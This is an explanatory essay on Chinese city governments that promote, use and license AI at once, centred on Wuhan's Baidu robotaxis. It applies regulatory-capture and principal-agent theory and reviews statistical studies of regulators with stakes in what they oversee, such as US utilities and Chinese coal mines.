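# When Local Governments Promote, Use and License AI at the Same Time

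## How a city comes to promote, use and license AI at the same time

Some city governments promote the local artificial intelligence industry, use its products in public services, and decide which companies may run those products in public, all at the same time. Wuhan, in central China, shows how this comes about. In August 2022 the internet company Baidu won approval there for a fully driverless commercial taxi service, the first such permit in China according to *More Than 100 Baidu Robotaxis Now Operating in Wuhan* (Hope, 2023). On 11 January 2023 the city government and Baidu agreed to launch the service together on a large scale, and the city promised to gradually open airports and highways to it (Gabriella, *Baidu inks agreement with Wuhan city for unmanned driving scale commercial operation*). On the evening of 31 March 2026 many of Baidu's cars stopped in the middle of the road. According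 to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police, traffic and transport officials dealt with the blocked streets, and the city's transport bureau began to look into the cause, so the city was now investigating a service it had permitted and promised to expand.

### Three roles

A government is a promoter when it acts to grow an industry, through funds, land, subsidies, targets or publicity. It is a deployer when it uses an AI system itself or has someone else run one for it. It is a licensor when it decides whether a company may operate an AI system in public. These roles are usually split among several departments that answer to the same mayor, so it matters how those departments deal with one another.

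Promoting and licensing overlap when a city licenses a company that it funds. *Governance of Emerging Autonomous Driving Development in China* (Xue, Xu and Mullen, 2020) lists government-led investment funds among the ways Chinese authorities backed self-driving cars. Promoting and using overlap in procurement. Beijing has tried out self-driving street sweepers and patrol vehicles (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*), and a city that orders such machines from a local firm becomes an early customer of the firm while getting its streets swept. Using and licensing overlap when a city's own service needs a city permit, as when a municipal bus company wants to put self-driving buses on the road.

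Wuhan comes close to promoting, using and licensing AI at the same time. Baidu runs the cars, so the city is not clearly a user, but it launched the taxi service jointly with Baidu, which goes beyond promotion.

### Level 4 and the permit stages

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually at Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 that China adopted as a national standard in 2021. At Level 2, the car assists a human driver. At Level 3, the car drives but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, it needs no human driver within set areas and conditions. If something goes wrong, it must bring itself to a safe state, though that may mean stopping in a traffic lane.

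Chinese cities let Level 4 cars onto public roads in stages, and the names and number of stages vary slightly by city. The Shanghai city government's *Measures for the Testing and Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2021), in force since February 2022, define four stages. "Intelligent connected vehicle" is the official Chinese term for cars of this kind.

| Stage | What the company may do | Fares | Who confirms or approves |
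|---|---|---|---|
| Road test | Test the driving functions on named roads, with only trained testers and dummy loads on board | No | The city's economy and informatisation commission |
| Demonstration application | Carry people or goods as a trial | No | The same commission and the transport department |
| Demonstration operation | Run a trial business | Yes, at rates the company sets out in its plan | The transport department |
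| Commercial service | Run an ordinary transport business | Yes | Several bodies: the vehicle needs product approval or an equivalent and police registration, and the operator needs a transport licence |

The first three stages are all based on a safety self-declaration, which the company writes and the departments confirm with help from outside bodies and experts. To move up a stage, a company's cars must have driven for a required distance or time without committing a traffic offence or causing an accident.

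In Shanghai, the commission that organises the check for road tests also writes the city's development plan for the industry, so the promoter has the most influence at the start. By the time companies charge fares, the transport department is in charge of the check, and it may also cap the number of vehicles in commercial service.

A permit's stage does not determine whether a person sits in the front of the car. In October 2026 the carmaker Xpeng obtained a demonstration-operation permit for its robotaxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this as the last major test before commercial approval. The permit covers the whole city, but Xpeng planned to wait until the following year to carry passengers without a safety driver. In the meantime it admitted riders by invitation code, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures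 L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). A licensor can therefore adjust the stage, the human presence on board, the fleet size and the area separately.

Wuhan quickly expanded its licensing of self-driving vehicles. It issued its first permits in September 2019 and over the next four years enlarged its driving zone seven times, to 1,100 square kilometres (Zhou, 2023, *Wuhan Becomes Third Chinese City to Issue Licenses*). By then 19 companies held some kind of licence, but only Baidu and the carmaker Dongfeng could operate a service.

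### Why the permits are in city hands

Chinese cities get their powers over self-driving cars from national ministries, and those powers are large because national law has lagged. In 2021 the ministries for industry, public security and transport issued trial rules for testing. The consultation draft, *Administrative Rules for Road Testing and Demonstration Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles (Trial)*, left provincial and city departments to write their own detailed rules and organise the tests. Cities still work from the 2021 rules. Xiamen's industry bureau, for example, cites them as the basis for its 2026 draft rules on road testing, demonstration application and demonstration operation.

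Legal scholars Yu and colleagues defend this order of events. They argue that Level 4 technology is immature, and that regulators have seen too few commercial services and accident disputes to know what a national statute should contain. It is also unclear who should be liable for a crash when the maker, the software developer, the operator and the passenger are different parties, and a national law would have to fit with existing laws on insurance, product quality and crime. China's Legislation Law allows local authorities to legislate first on matters it does not reserve for the central government, including road traffic. As a precedent, the provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang regulated electric bicycles before there was comprehensive national legislation.

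Most of this is a persuasive account of why cities went first. Yu and colleagues also favour local legislation because regulatory competition between cities will help the industry grow, an argument that deserves more suspicion. Competition may well have that effect, but it also gives a city that attracts companies with friendly rules a reason to grant licences easily.

National rules on self-driving cars are expanding. A mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). On 25 August 2026 the national legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on self-driving cars. Under the draft, a car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before it could be registered, and the manufacturer or importer would be penalised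 for offences that occur while the car is driving itself, according to Wu's *Road Traffic Safety Law to Be Revised* (2026). The law professor Zheng Zhifeng, quoted in Liu's *First Major Overhaul of the Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026), calls the revision the first recognition of self-driving cars in a Chinese national law.

The ministries can also step in directly, so cities hold their power over robotaxis only as long as the ministries allow it. After the Wuhan stoppage, the ministries suspended new Level 4 permits and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

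### Who licenses elsewhere

Dubai gives all three roles to one city body. The emirate's Roads and Transport Authority licenses self-driving vehicles under a 2023 law, runs the metro and buses, and works towards an official target of making a quarter of all trips driverless by 2030. Chinese cities at least divide the roles among several departments, whose heads can disagree.

California does not let cities license self-driving cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy them, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed two companies to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials, who had no power to refuse. This keeps licensing out of the hands of the city that hosts the industry, but the licensor may still have an interest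 in the outcome, since a state government may want the industry as much as any mayor does.

*How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) compares Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan with that of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in San Francisco. Baidu's had grown faster and covered more ground. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to government direction, policy support, infrastructure and business models, and less to technology. They also contrast the entrepreneurial habits of Chinese local government with the several layers of regulation in the United States. The finding fits the idea that a city which both promotes and licenses AI moves faster, but the two cities differ in too many other respects to show how much of the speed came from that combination. Fleet size and coverage also measure only growth, so they don't show whether anyone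 checked the cars less carefully.

### Conflict, capture and independence

A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias an official decision, whether or not it does. Shanghai's economy commission has had one since the city's rules took effect, because it both plans the industry's growth and checks its road tests. It would have one even if every check were perfect. Scholars can have conflicts of interest too. Baidu and Huawei funded two of the research projects behind the article by Yu and colleagues, who disclose this on its first page. This is a reason to read their case for local legislation carefully, but it isn't evidence that the funding influenced it.

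Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence makes regulation serve that industry. It is a much harder charge to prove, because it requires showing both that decisions favour the industry and that lobbying, jobs or dependence produced them. A mayor who approves robotaxis with little scrutiny because the city's plan calls for them has not been captured. The company gets the same lenient treatment, but stricter lobbying rules would not change it. In 2020, Xue and colleagues found something closer to the conditions for capture. Companies were working through alliances to shape policy while officials mostly followed with cautious guidance documents, and it was unclear whether the companies' chosen direction matched the government's goals.

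Oversight independence is the ability to refuse, suspend, investigate and publish against the promoter's interest. It can exist despite a conflict of interest, if the transport department can refuse the industry department and its refusal holds. It can also be missing without a conflict, for example when an inspector with no stake in the industry has no access to the cars' data.

### Five signs of independence

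An ability is hard to observe directly, but one can observe what officials have done with it. Five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Has the overseer refused or limited a permit? An authority that grants every application may simply have received good ones, so one refusal is more informative than a long run of approvals. Limits on routes, fleet size or driving without a safety driver count as well. The record can still be ambiguous. Only two of Wuhan's 19 licensed companies could operate a service in 2023, which may mean that officials were strict or that the other 17 were not ready.

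2. Has it suspended a service without an order from above? Most cities have the power on paper. In Shanghai the departments can suspend a company that will not correct its faults, and must end the activities of one that causes a serious accident. The question is whether a city has ever used such a power of its own accord. A pause that the company chooses for itself does not count, and neither does a freeze that ministries impose, since a city that obeys a ministry shows only that the ministry is independent.

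3. Does someone outside the promoting body investigate incidents? Under Shanghai's 2021 rules the company analyses its own accident and reports to the police. Under the Shanghai economy and informatisation commission's undated draft revision of its rules on testing and demonstration, the report would go instead to a working group that the commission leads and to which the police belong. Either way the first account of what happened comes from the company, so much depends on who has the standing and the data to contradict it.

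4. Does anyone publish the causes? This is the easiest of the five to check, and without it outsiders can hardly judge the other four. A promise is not enough. Wuhan's transport bureau said in April 2026 that it would make its findings public, and five months later Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily's report on the restart of the service in Wuhan (2026).

5. Does someone other than the promoter decide on the restart? The pressure on officials is probably greatest here, because every idle week costs the company money and embarrasses the city that invited it. It is also where the rules tend to be thinnest. In Shanghai a suspension lasts until the company has finished its corrections, and the 2021 rules leave open who decides that it has.

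## Why theory expects the combined roles to weaken oversight

Economists have written about biased regulators for more than fifty years, and most of them start with a company that wants something from the government. This theory only partly fits a city that funds robotaxis, because the city may want to approve the cars before anyone has lobbied it.

### What industries want from regulators

The usual starting point is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now cite the article for the idea of "regulatory capture", though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

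Stigler's reasoning starts from the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. A government can tax the public to subsidize an industry. It can also keep new rivals out of a market, help products that go with the industry's own, hinder substitutes, and fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. The American oil industry, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

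Robotaxi companies could use all four kinds of help. In Wuhan, for example, the right to run a service was worth more to Baidu because most other licensed companies lacked it.

According to Stigler, the public tolerates favours to an industry because each voter loses very little from any one favour and would have to spend time finding out about it, while the industry stands to gain a lot. A politician who turns down ten large industries will face ten well-funded enemies at the next election, and most of the people who benefited will never know. The point about politicians depends on elections and campaign money, so it applies poorly to a Chinese city, whose leaders the Communist Party appoints. The imbalance in attention still applies there, because a robotaxi company follows permit decisions much more closely than pedestrians do.

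Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. They also set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler's attempt to explain when states began to license occupations was less successful, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A reappraisal in ProMarket fifty years later puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

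### How an agency can favour a company quietly

Stigler said little about how an official delivers a favour. According to *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, economists addressed this gap with three-level models of a government, an agency and a company. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal article 1991) built such a model with the US Congress at the top.

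The company's costs depend partly on whether its technology is efficient, which the company knows and Congress does not. The agency investigates and sometimes finds out. It can then prove what it found or claim to have found nothing. An efficient company gains an amount R from that silence, because Congress then has to pay it as if its costs might be high. The company can pass some of R to the agency's staff through a future job, friendly relations or occasionally a bribe. Such favours are awkward and sometimes illegal, so a favour worth one dollar to the agency costs the company 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the waste. The agency can therefore gain at most R / (1 + λ) by keeping quiet.

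Congress has two remedies. It can reward the agency for reporting, by at least R / (1 + λ), where R is the company's gain from the agency's silence. If R is 10 million and λ is 0.25, a reward of 8 million is enough. Congress can also reduce R by giving the company a contract that makes secrecy less profitable, but this also gives the company less reason to cut its costs. The best policy in the model combines the two. If Congress is willing to do without an inefficient company, an efficient one gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so R falls to zero. A city that has announced a target for its robotaxi fleet would have trouble threatening to do without a company.

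The agency in this model can withhold facts but can't invent them, so a group has more influence if it gains from the government's ignorance. Laffont and Tirole wrote about costs and prices, but the same reasoning can be applied to safety. A company that wants a software fault to stay unknown needs the transport department only to stay silent, while residents need it to find the fault, report it and act on it.

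The model also assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. In a city with a stake in the company, the mayor's office takes the place of Congress. It has little reason to reward the transport department for reporting a fault that would delay the city's own plan, and it may prefer not to hear about it, so the company doesn't have to pay anyone to keep quiet.

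### Capture and other kinds of bias

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, would not call this capture, because it lacks "the intent and action of the industry itself". In their view, anyone who alleges capture should set out a view of the public interest that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. A motive is not enough, and neither is proof that a company benefited from a rule, since companies can also benefit from officials' mistakes or from rules that serve the public.

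These are demanding tests, and Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases. But they think people much more often make the mistake of seeing a case where there is none. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their conclusion to the same book, they describe the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters. Scholars long blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

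Another of their cases, the US Minerals Management Service, is closer to a city that promotes AI. The agency collected royalties from offshore oil drilling and also policed its safety, and many people regard it as a model of capture. Christopher Carrigan found that industry pressure was only part of the cause. Voters and elected legislators also pushed the agency towards the industry, and the legislators had given it potentially incompatible aims. Harmful policy can also arise without industry pressure. The economist Andrei Shleifer, according to ProMarket, points to ideology, ignorance and the narrow missions of regulators.

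Carpenter and Moss also distinguish kinds and degrees of capture. Stigler worried about companies that obtain rules to keep out rivals. In corrosive capture, companies instead get existing rules weakened or loosely enforced. This seems the more likely danger with robotaxi safety, although a company could want strict rules for newcomers and loose checks for itself. Capture can also be weak, meaning that the public still gains from the regulation, but less than it should.

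The difference matters for the remedy, because Stigler's followers often argued that the answer to capture was deregulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues similarly for governing AI through general contract and injury law, partly because large technology companies would shape any AI-specific rules. This argument doesn't fit a city with a stake in AI. If the city abolished its permits, it would keep its investment fund and growth targets but lose the department that could turn a company down.

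### An example with no lobbying in it

In a hypothetical case, a company asks to expand its robotaxi fleet. The expansion would bring the city 100 million yuan through investment, taxes and a rise in the value of the city's shares, but would cause an expected public harm of 120 million yuan. Each possible accident or blockage counts toward that harm at its cost multiplied by its probability. The public as a whole would lose 20 million yuan, so the city should refuse.

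But some of the harm falls on the people who get hurt, their families, insurers and neighbouring cities. If the city bears 30% of it, the city weighs 36 million of harm against 100 million of benefit, and approves. It refuses only when its share of the harm exceeds the benefit divided by the total harm, here 100/120, or about 83%.

Nobody in this example has lobbied or bribed anyone, and every official may have added up the city's interests honestly. But the result depends on a large benefit. If the expansion brought in only 30 million, a city that bore 30% of the harm would refuse it.

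An expected harm is also easy to overlook. The 120 million might be a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs 1.2 billion. If the city approved the expansion, it would collect its money and, nine times out of ten, see no accident. Its officials might conclude that the risk had been small all along. If they lowered their estimate of the expected harm to 60 million, the city would approve even if it had to pay for every accident itself. Liability therefore helps only if someone gives the city an honest estimate of the risk.

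### Duties that are hard to measure

A city's leaders might care about safety and still get too little of it from their staff. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several duties, some easier to measure than others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching good writing. A factory worker paid per item may let quality slip or neglect the machines.

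In their model a worker chooses how much effort, t, to put into each duty, and earns a basic wage plus a bonus on each measured result. The employer sets the bonus rates, α, to make the following as large as possible:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

B is the value of the work to the employer and C is the cost of the effort to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and with the errors in measurement, Σ. The employer also has to allow for the worker choosing the effort that maximizes the bonus minus C. When duties compete for the same attention, a higher bonus on one draws effort away from the others. So the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the bonus on the others should be, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage.

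A city can count investment and vehicles every month, but not the accidents its checks prevented. A year without a serious crash may be the result of careful checks or luck. An office that is responsible for both growth and safety will therefore tend to put its effort into growth, even if its staff would be good safety inspectors in another job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to make one person responsible for each duty, and to give the easily measured duties to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two have identical abilities. The first worker should get strong incentives and the second weak ones. Employers can also protect a neglected duty by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. This suggests that a city should have an investment office with targets and a separate safety office without them, whose inspectors hold no shares in the companies they check. Shanghai's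 economy commission combines the two jobs, which the theory warns against.

Holmstrom and Milgrom needed some extra assumptions to get their results on job design, which they call suggestive. The employer in their model wants both duties done well, but in practice a mayor whose own superiors look mainly at growth has skewed incentives too, and may pressure the safety office however carefully its duties are defined.

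### The case for combining the roles

The most convincing of several good arguments for combined roles is that a combined body may know more about the AI it oversees. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments find it very hard to turn legal requirements for AI into technical ones, and that nearly all of them have fallen back on outside standards bodies. A city that owns part of a company, or runs self-driving buses itself, may see faults that an outside inspector would miss. Suppose a combined body learns of 80% of serious faults and acts on half of them, while a separate body learns of 30% and acts on all of them. The combined body deals with 40% of the faults and the separate one with 30%, so the combined body does better despite its bias. Moss and Carpenter report a related argument by Nolan McCarty that, in very complex fields, a regulator that depends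 on industry for information may reach decisions that favour industry and still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation at all.

A city can obtain knowledge without owning anything, which weakens this argument. The city can demand driving data as a condition of the permit, or pay outside experts. Hadfield and Clark themselves want both expertise and independence. They propose that governments license private regulators, judge them by results such as accident rates, and require AI companies to buy their services. (Clark works at the AI company Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.) A company that chooses and pays its own regulator creates a new conflict of interest, so the scheme would depend on how strictly the government supervised the private regulators.

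Co-ordination is another reason to combine the roles. An office that looks only at harm makes the opposite mistake to the city in the example, because it would turn down an expansion that brought 100 million yuan of benefits and 20 million of harm. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, such refusals would also lead to more deaths. A promoter also has more ways to press a company, since it can hold back land or money until the company repairs a fault. Separation has drawbacks in other workplaces as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention work by the economist Hideshi Itoh on when an employer does better to have workers help one another. Still, departments can co-ordinate without merging, since a transport department can consult the industry department and keep the final decision.

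Concern for its reputation can also make a city with a stake in the industry more careful. A city that has presented itself as the home of robotaxis loses more from a bad crash than a city that merely tolerates them. In the example, the city gains 64 million yuan from the expansion by its own reckoning. It would refuse the expansion if it also expected to lose 70 million because a serious accident might drive investors away.

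This works only if officials expect the public to find out what went wrong. After an accident, a city that fears for its reputation has a reason to keep the cause secret. If officials expect to be able to do so, the fear gives them little reason to be careful beforehand. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage, for example, stayed undisclosed for months.

Rivalry between cities has a similar limit. Companies might want a permit from a strict city because passengers and other cities would trust it. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* offers some general support, arguing that an institution's performance depends more on features such as whether others can contest it than on whether it is a regulator, a court or a private arrangement. But this works only if passengers and other cities can see which city is strict. If they can see only fleet size and approval speed, cities will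 compete on those.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that a city that promotes and licenses AI will approve many permits quickly, so a long list of approvals isn't evidence for one over the other. Nor is a low number of reported accidents, which can result from either careful oversight or concealment.

More useful evidence would come from organisations that don't answer to the city, such as insurers and hospitals. If a stake weakens oversight, the gap between the city's count of accidents and theirs should be wider where the stake is larger. If combined bodies do know more, the gap should not widen with the stake, and injuries per kilometre should be lower on the outside count. Combined bodies should also find more faults before an accident, and their permit records should contain conditions the companies did not propose.

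Researchers could also compare two companies with similar driving records in the same city, where the city owns shares in only one. Easier terms for that company would suggest bias. They would show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the company had done something to obtain them. If companies that never lobbied got the same easy terms, the city's own interest would be the better explanation. Researchers could also test whether officials are laxer where other people bear more of the harm, as the worked example suggests, for instance on motorways that lead into a neighbouring city.

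Comparisons between cities are harder to interpret, because cities don't acquire their stakes at random. Companies may choose places where checks were already weak, and an ambitious city may hire better engineers as well as set up a fund. Researchers learn more by following the same city before and after it buys a stake or moves licensing to another department, and comparing it with cities that made no such change over the same years, since the cars are improving everywhere. Robotaxi services are so new that few such changes have happened, so the statistical evidence comes mainly from older industries such as mines and utilities.

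## Statistical studies of governments that regulate what they own or promote

The best statistical evidence on regulators with a stake in what they regulate comes from American power plants, hospitals and waterworks, and from Chinese mines, factories and rivers. No study covers a government that promotes, uses and licenses the same thing, but several test one part of that arrangement. Some parts seem to do far more damage than others.

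### Publicly owned plants and their inspectors

American environmental law applies to both public and private waterworks. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, expected public ones to break the law more often and to be penalized less. A private firm can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the head of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money. A fine on a public utility takes money from the same public that the regulator protects, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close the only waterworks in town. Public bodies also have political allies who can help them avoid regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for example, lost a long fight with regulators and the courts over its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption through legislation.

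Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on federal Clean Air Act records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on federal Safe Drinking Water Act records for 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. Public and private hospitals do much the same work, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a city incinerator with an aluminium smelter. The regressions also controlled for state, year, earlier violations, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county.

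| Outcome | Public facilities, compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | About 9% more often | Yes |
| "High-priority violator" of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more often | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act breach | 1% less likely | No |
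| A fine after a Clean Air Act breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break more rules is firmer than the evidence that regulators are lenient with them, because among the results on leniency, only the one on fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the result in the last row counts even though it is not significant, since their data cover nearly every large utility. But even a complete record is affected by chance, such as which utility an inspector happened to visit that year, and they ran significance tests to account for it.

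The widest gap was in monitoring violations, which are failures to take samples, analyse them properly or report on time. Konisky and Teodoro think these are the best evidence of how well a utility is managed, since it can exceed a health limit merely because its river is dirty. If a city that runs its own AI system has the same weakness, the first signs will probably be skipped tests and late reports.

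None of the facilities changed owner in the analysis, so a hidden difference between public and private facilities could explain the gap in compliance. For example, public bodies often have to serve places that no company wants. The gap in Clean Air Act violations was also no longer statistically significant when the comparison included every kind of large polluter. An earlier study of drinking water, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, had concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro point to several differences in its results. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions in *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Indiana University's press release on his study with Teodoro.

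Most of the public owners in these data were local governments, and their regulators were state and federal agencies. These agencies did not answer to the owners but still imposed fewer fines on them. A municipal bus company that wants a permit for self-driving buses applies to a department under the same mayor. That is a closer relationship than any in these data, so less leniency would be surprising.

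### Taxes and inspectors in the same hands

Changes in China's coal industry came close to an experiment on this closer relationship. In March 1998 the central government transferred the large state coal mines, which were losing money, to the provinces in the hope that provincial control would make them more profitable. Each province then collected its mines' taxes and supervised their safety. In February 2001 a new national agency took back safety supervision.

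Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, followed 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Over that period, an average of 2.5 miners died per million tonnes of coal. In the three years of provincial control, the rate was higher by about half that average. Greater output does not explain the increase, because death rates tended to be lower where production was higher.

The reform reached every province at once, so this comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes in the coal industry in those years. Jia and Nie therefore looked for provinces where officials and mines could more easily have made secret deals. In each province, one vice-governor was responsible for industrial safety. Jia and Nie traced the careers of all 71 people who held the post, and assumed that those born in the province would have the local friendships and trust that illegal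 deals depend on.

Under provincial control, provinces with a native vice-governor had about four more deaths per million tonnes than the others, when the average was 3.3. There was no such gap before 1998 or after 2001. If natives were worse administrators, or if Beijing had sent them to the most dangerous provinces, the gap should have appeared in those years too.

The result rests on only 22 provinces and is only marginally significant under the most cautious way of calculating the statistical error. Jia and Nie got a similar answer when they counted deaths instead of death rates, and when they dropped an extreme value from Zhejiang in 1998. Their figures on the number of accidents were too incomplete to be conclusive. Nobody observed the deals themselves. These numbers come from the 2011 draft. The published article, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2017),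 kept both main findings but described the first as a correlation.

The draft also includes a model of the deal, in which a mine pays officials to let it use a cheaper and more dangerous method. If t is the tax rate on coal and s is the local government's share of that tax, the officials ask for this fraction of the mine's after-tax income:

k = (1 − t − st) / (2(1 − t))

With a tax of 30%, a local government that keeps none of the tax asks for a bribe of half the mine's income. One that keeps all of it asks for only 29%, because a larger bribe would reduce the mine's output and therefore the government's tax revenue. The more a government earns openly from an industry, the smaller the bribe it needs to look away. The earlier example of a city that approves a harmful robotaxi expansion without a bribe is an extreme case of this.

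Many of the accidents came from everyday decisions about how to run a mine. In October 2010, for instance, 32 miners died in a gas explosion in Henan, 22 hours after the gas had passed the permitted level and the managers had ignored the warning. An inspection before the mine opened would not have caught that. Robotaxi permits have the same limitation, since a company can pass its road tests and later reduce the staff who monitor the cars.

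### Former mayors in the boardroom

In the coal study, the effects of a provincial government's income from the mines and of an official's personal friendships are hard to separate. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, isolated the effect of personal connections. They counted 1,332 workplace deaths from 2008 to 2013 at about 275 listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction. They called a company connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of its city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

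Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and the others had 0.024. Connected companies were also larger, but their death rate was still two to three times as high after adjustment for size, industry, province and other differences. Fisman and Wang also found that the same company had a higher death rate in years with a connected manager than in years without one. *The mortality cost of political connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2013), an earlier draft, put the rate at five times that of other companies.

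The inspection records suggest a reason. Connections seem to have kept inspectors away from companies until somebody died, and then stopped protecting them. Among companies whose status changed during the study, the press reported no major safety violations at connected companies in years without a death, compared with a rate of 4.6% at unconnected companies. In years with a death, the rate was about 16% for both groups. The gap in years without a death could still be due to chance, since a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in nine. Environmental fines showed a similar pattern, with 7% of connected companies fined in a year, compared with 17% of unconnected companies.

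Fisman and Wang considered other explanations. Former officials might be bad managers, but their companies were more profitable. Companies that foresaw accidents might have hired former officials to deal with the consequences, but then investors should not have reacted strongly to the accidents. Instead, the share prices of connected companies fell over 8% further than those of other companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. Fisman and Wang acknowledge that this evidence does not prove that the connections caused the deaths.

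Governments held large stakes in many of these companies, but the size of the stake did not consistently predict deaths once the regression included the other factors. This counts against the idea that public ownership is the main problem. However, the measure combines shares held by cities, provinces and the central government. A local inspector may not care about a central ministry's shares but may care a great deal about those held by the mayor's investment fund, so the result doesn't rule out a problem when a city owns part of a robotaxi company.

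### Officials judged on safety figures

China's workplace inspectors belong mostly to local safety boards, which may lack independence from local leaders whose careers depend on investment and growth. One remedy is to make those careers depend on safety too. In 2004 the central government began setting each province a yearly limit on accident deaths, known as a "death ceiling". From 2005 provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their safety targets. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted such rules.

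The rules appear to have almost eliminated the extra danger at connected companies. Fisman and Wang found that in provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at the others. Death rates were falling everywhere in these years, so the rules may explain little of the 30% fall.

Officials whose promotion depends on the death count also help produce it. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined the ceilings on deaths using provincial figures for 2005 to 2012. Because accidents are hard to time, a province with a ceiling of 100 deaths should end the year with 101 or 102 about as often as with 98 or 99. Instead, reported totals bunched just below the ceiling and were scarce just above it.

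Some of the bunching could reflect honest effort, since an official close to the limit in November may send out more inspectors. But inspectors can't control accidents precisely enough to repeatedly keep a province one or two deaths under its limit. Altered or delayed reports are a more likely explanation for much of the bunching.

This also casts doubt on the fall of 86%. Officials under the promotion rules had more reason to hide deaths, and a company run by a former mayor could easily have helped them. Fisman and Wang did check their main result for concealment, and found that accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide, were also about three times as common at connected companies. But they regard their results on the promotion rules as only suggestive, partly because provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and those with more coal mining were more likely to.

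Even if the deaths did fall, officials may have relaxed enforcement in other areas. In provinces with the promotion rules, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to receive an environmental fine, while in provinces without the rules there was hardly any difference. Fisman and Wang suggest that the companies used their influence to escape pollution rules once they could no longer use it to escape safety rules. The theory of workers with several duties predicts a similar shift.

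Misreporting can also determine which officials are promoted. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied how well Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy. Officials' self-reported results predicted which mayors were promoted, but a measure that officials had not manipulated did not. A government that promotes officials based on self-reported safety may therefore select for skill at reporting.

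Independent instruments remove part of this problem. From 2003, China's central government used readings from several hundred of its own water monitoring stations to help decide which local officials to promote. A station on a river detects only pollution released upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream of a station with factories just downstream. The two groups are on the same stretch of river, so any sharp difference between them at the station probably comes from how officials treated them.

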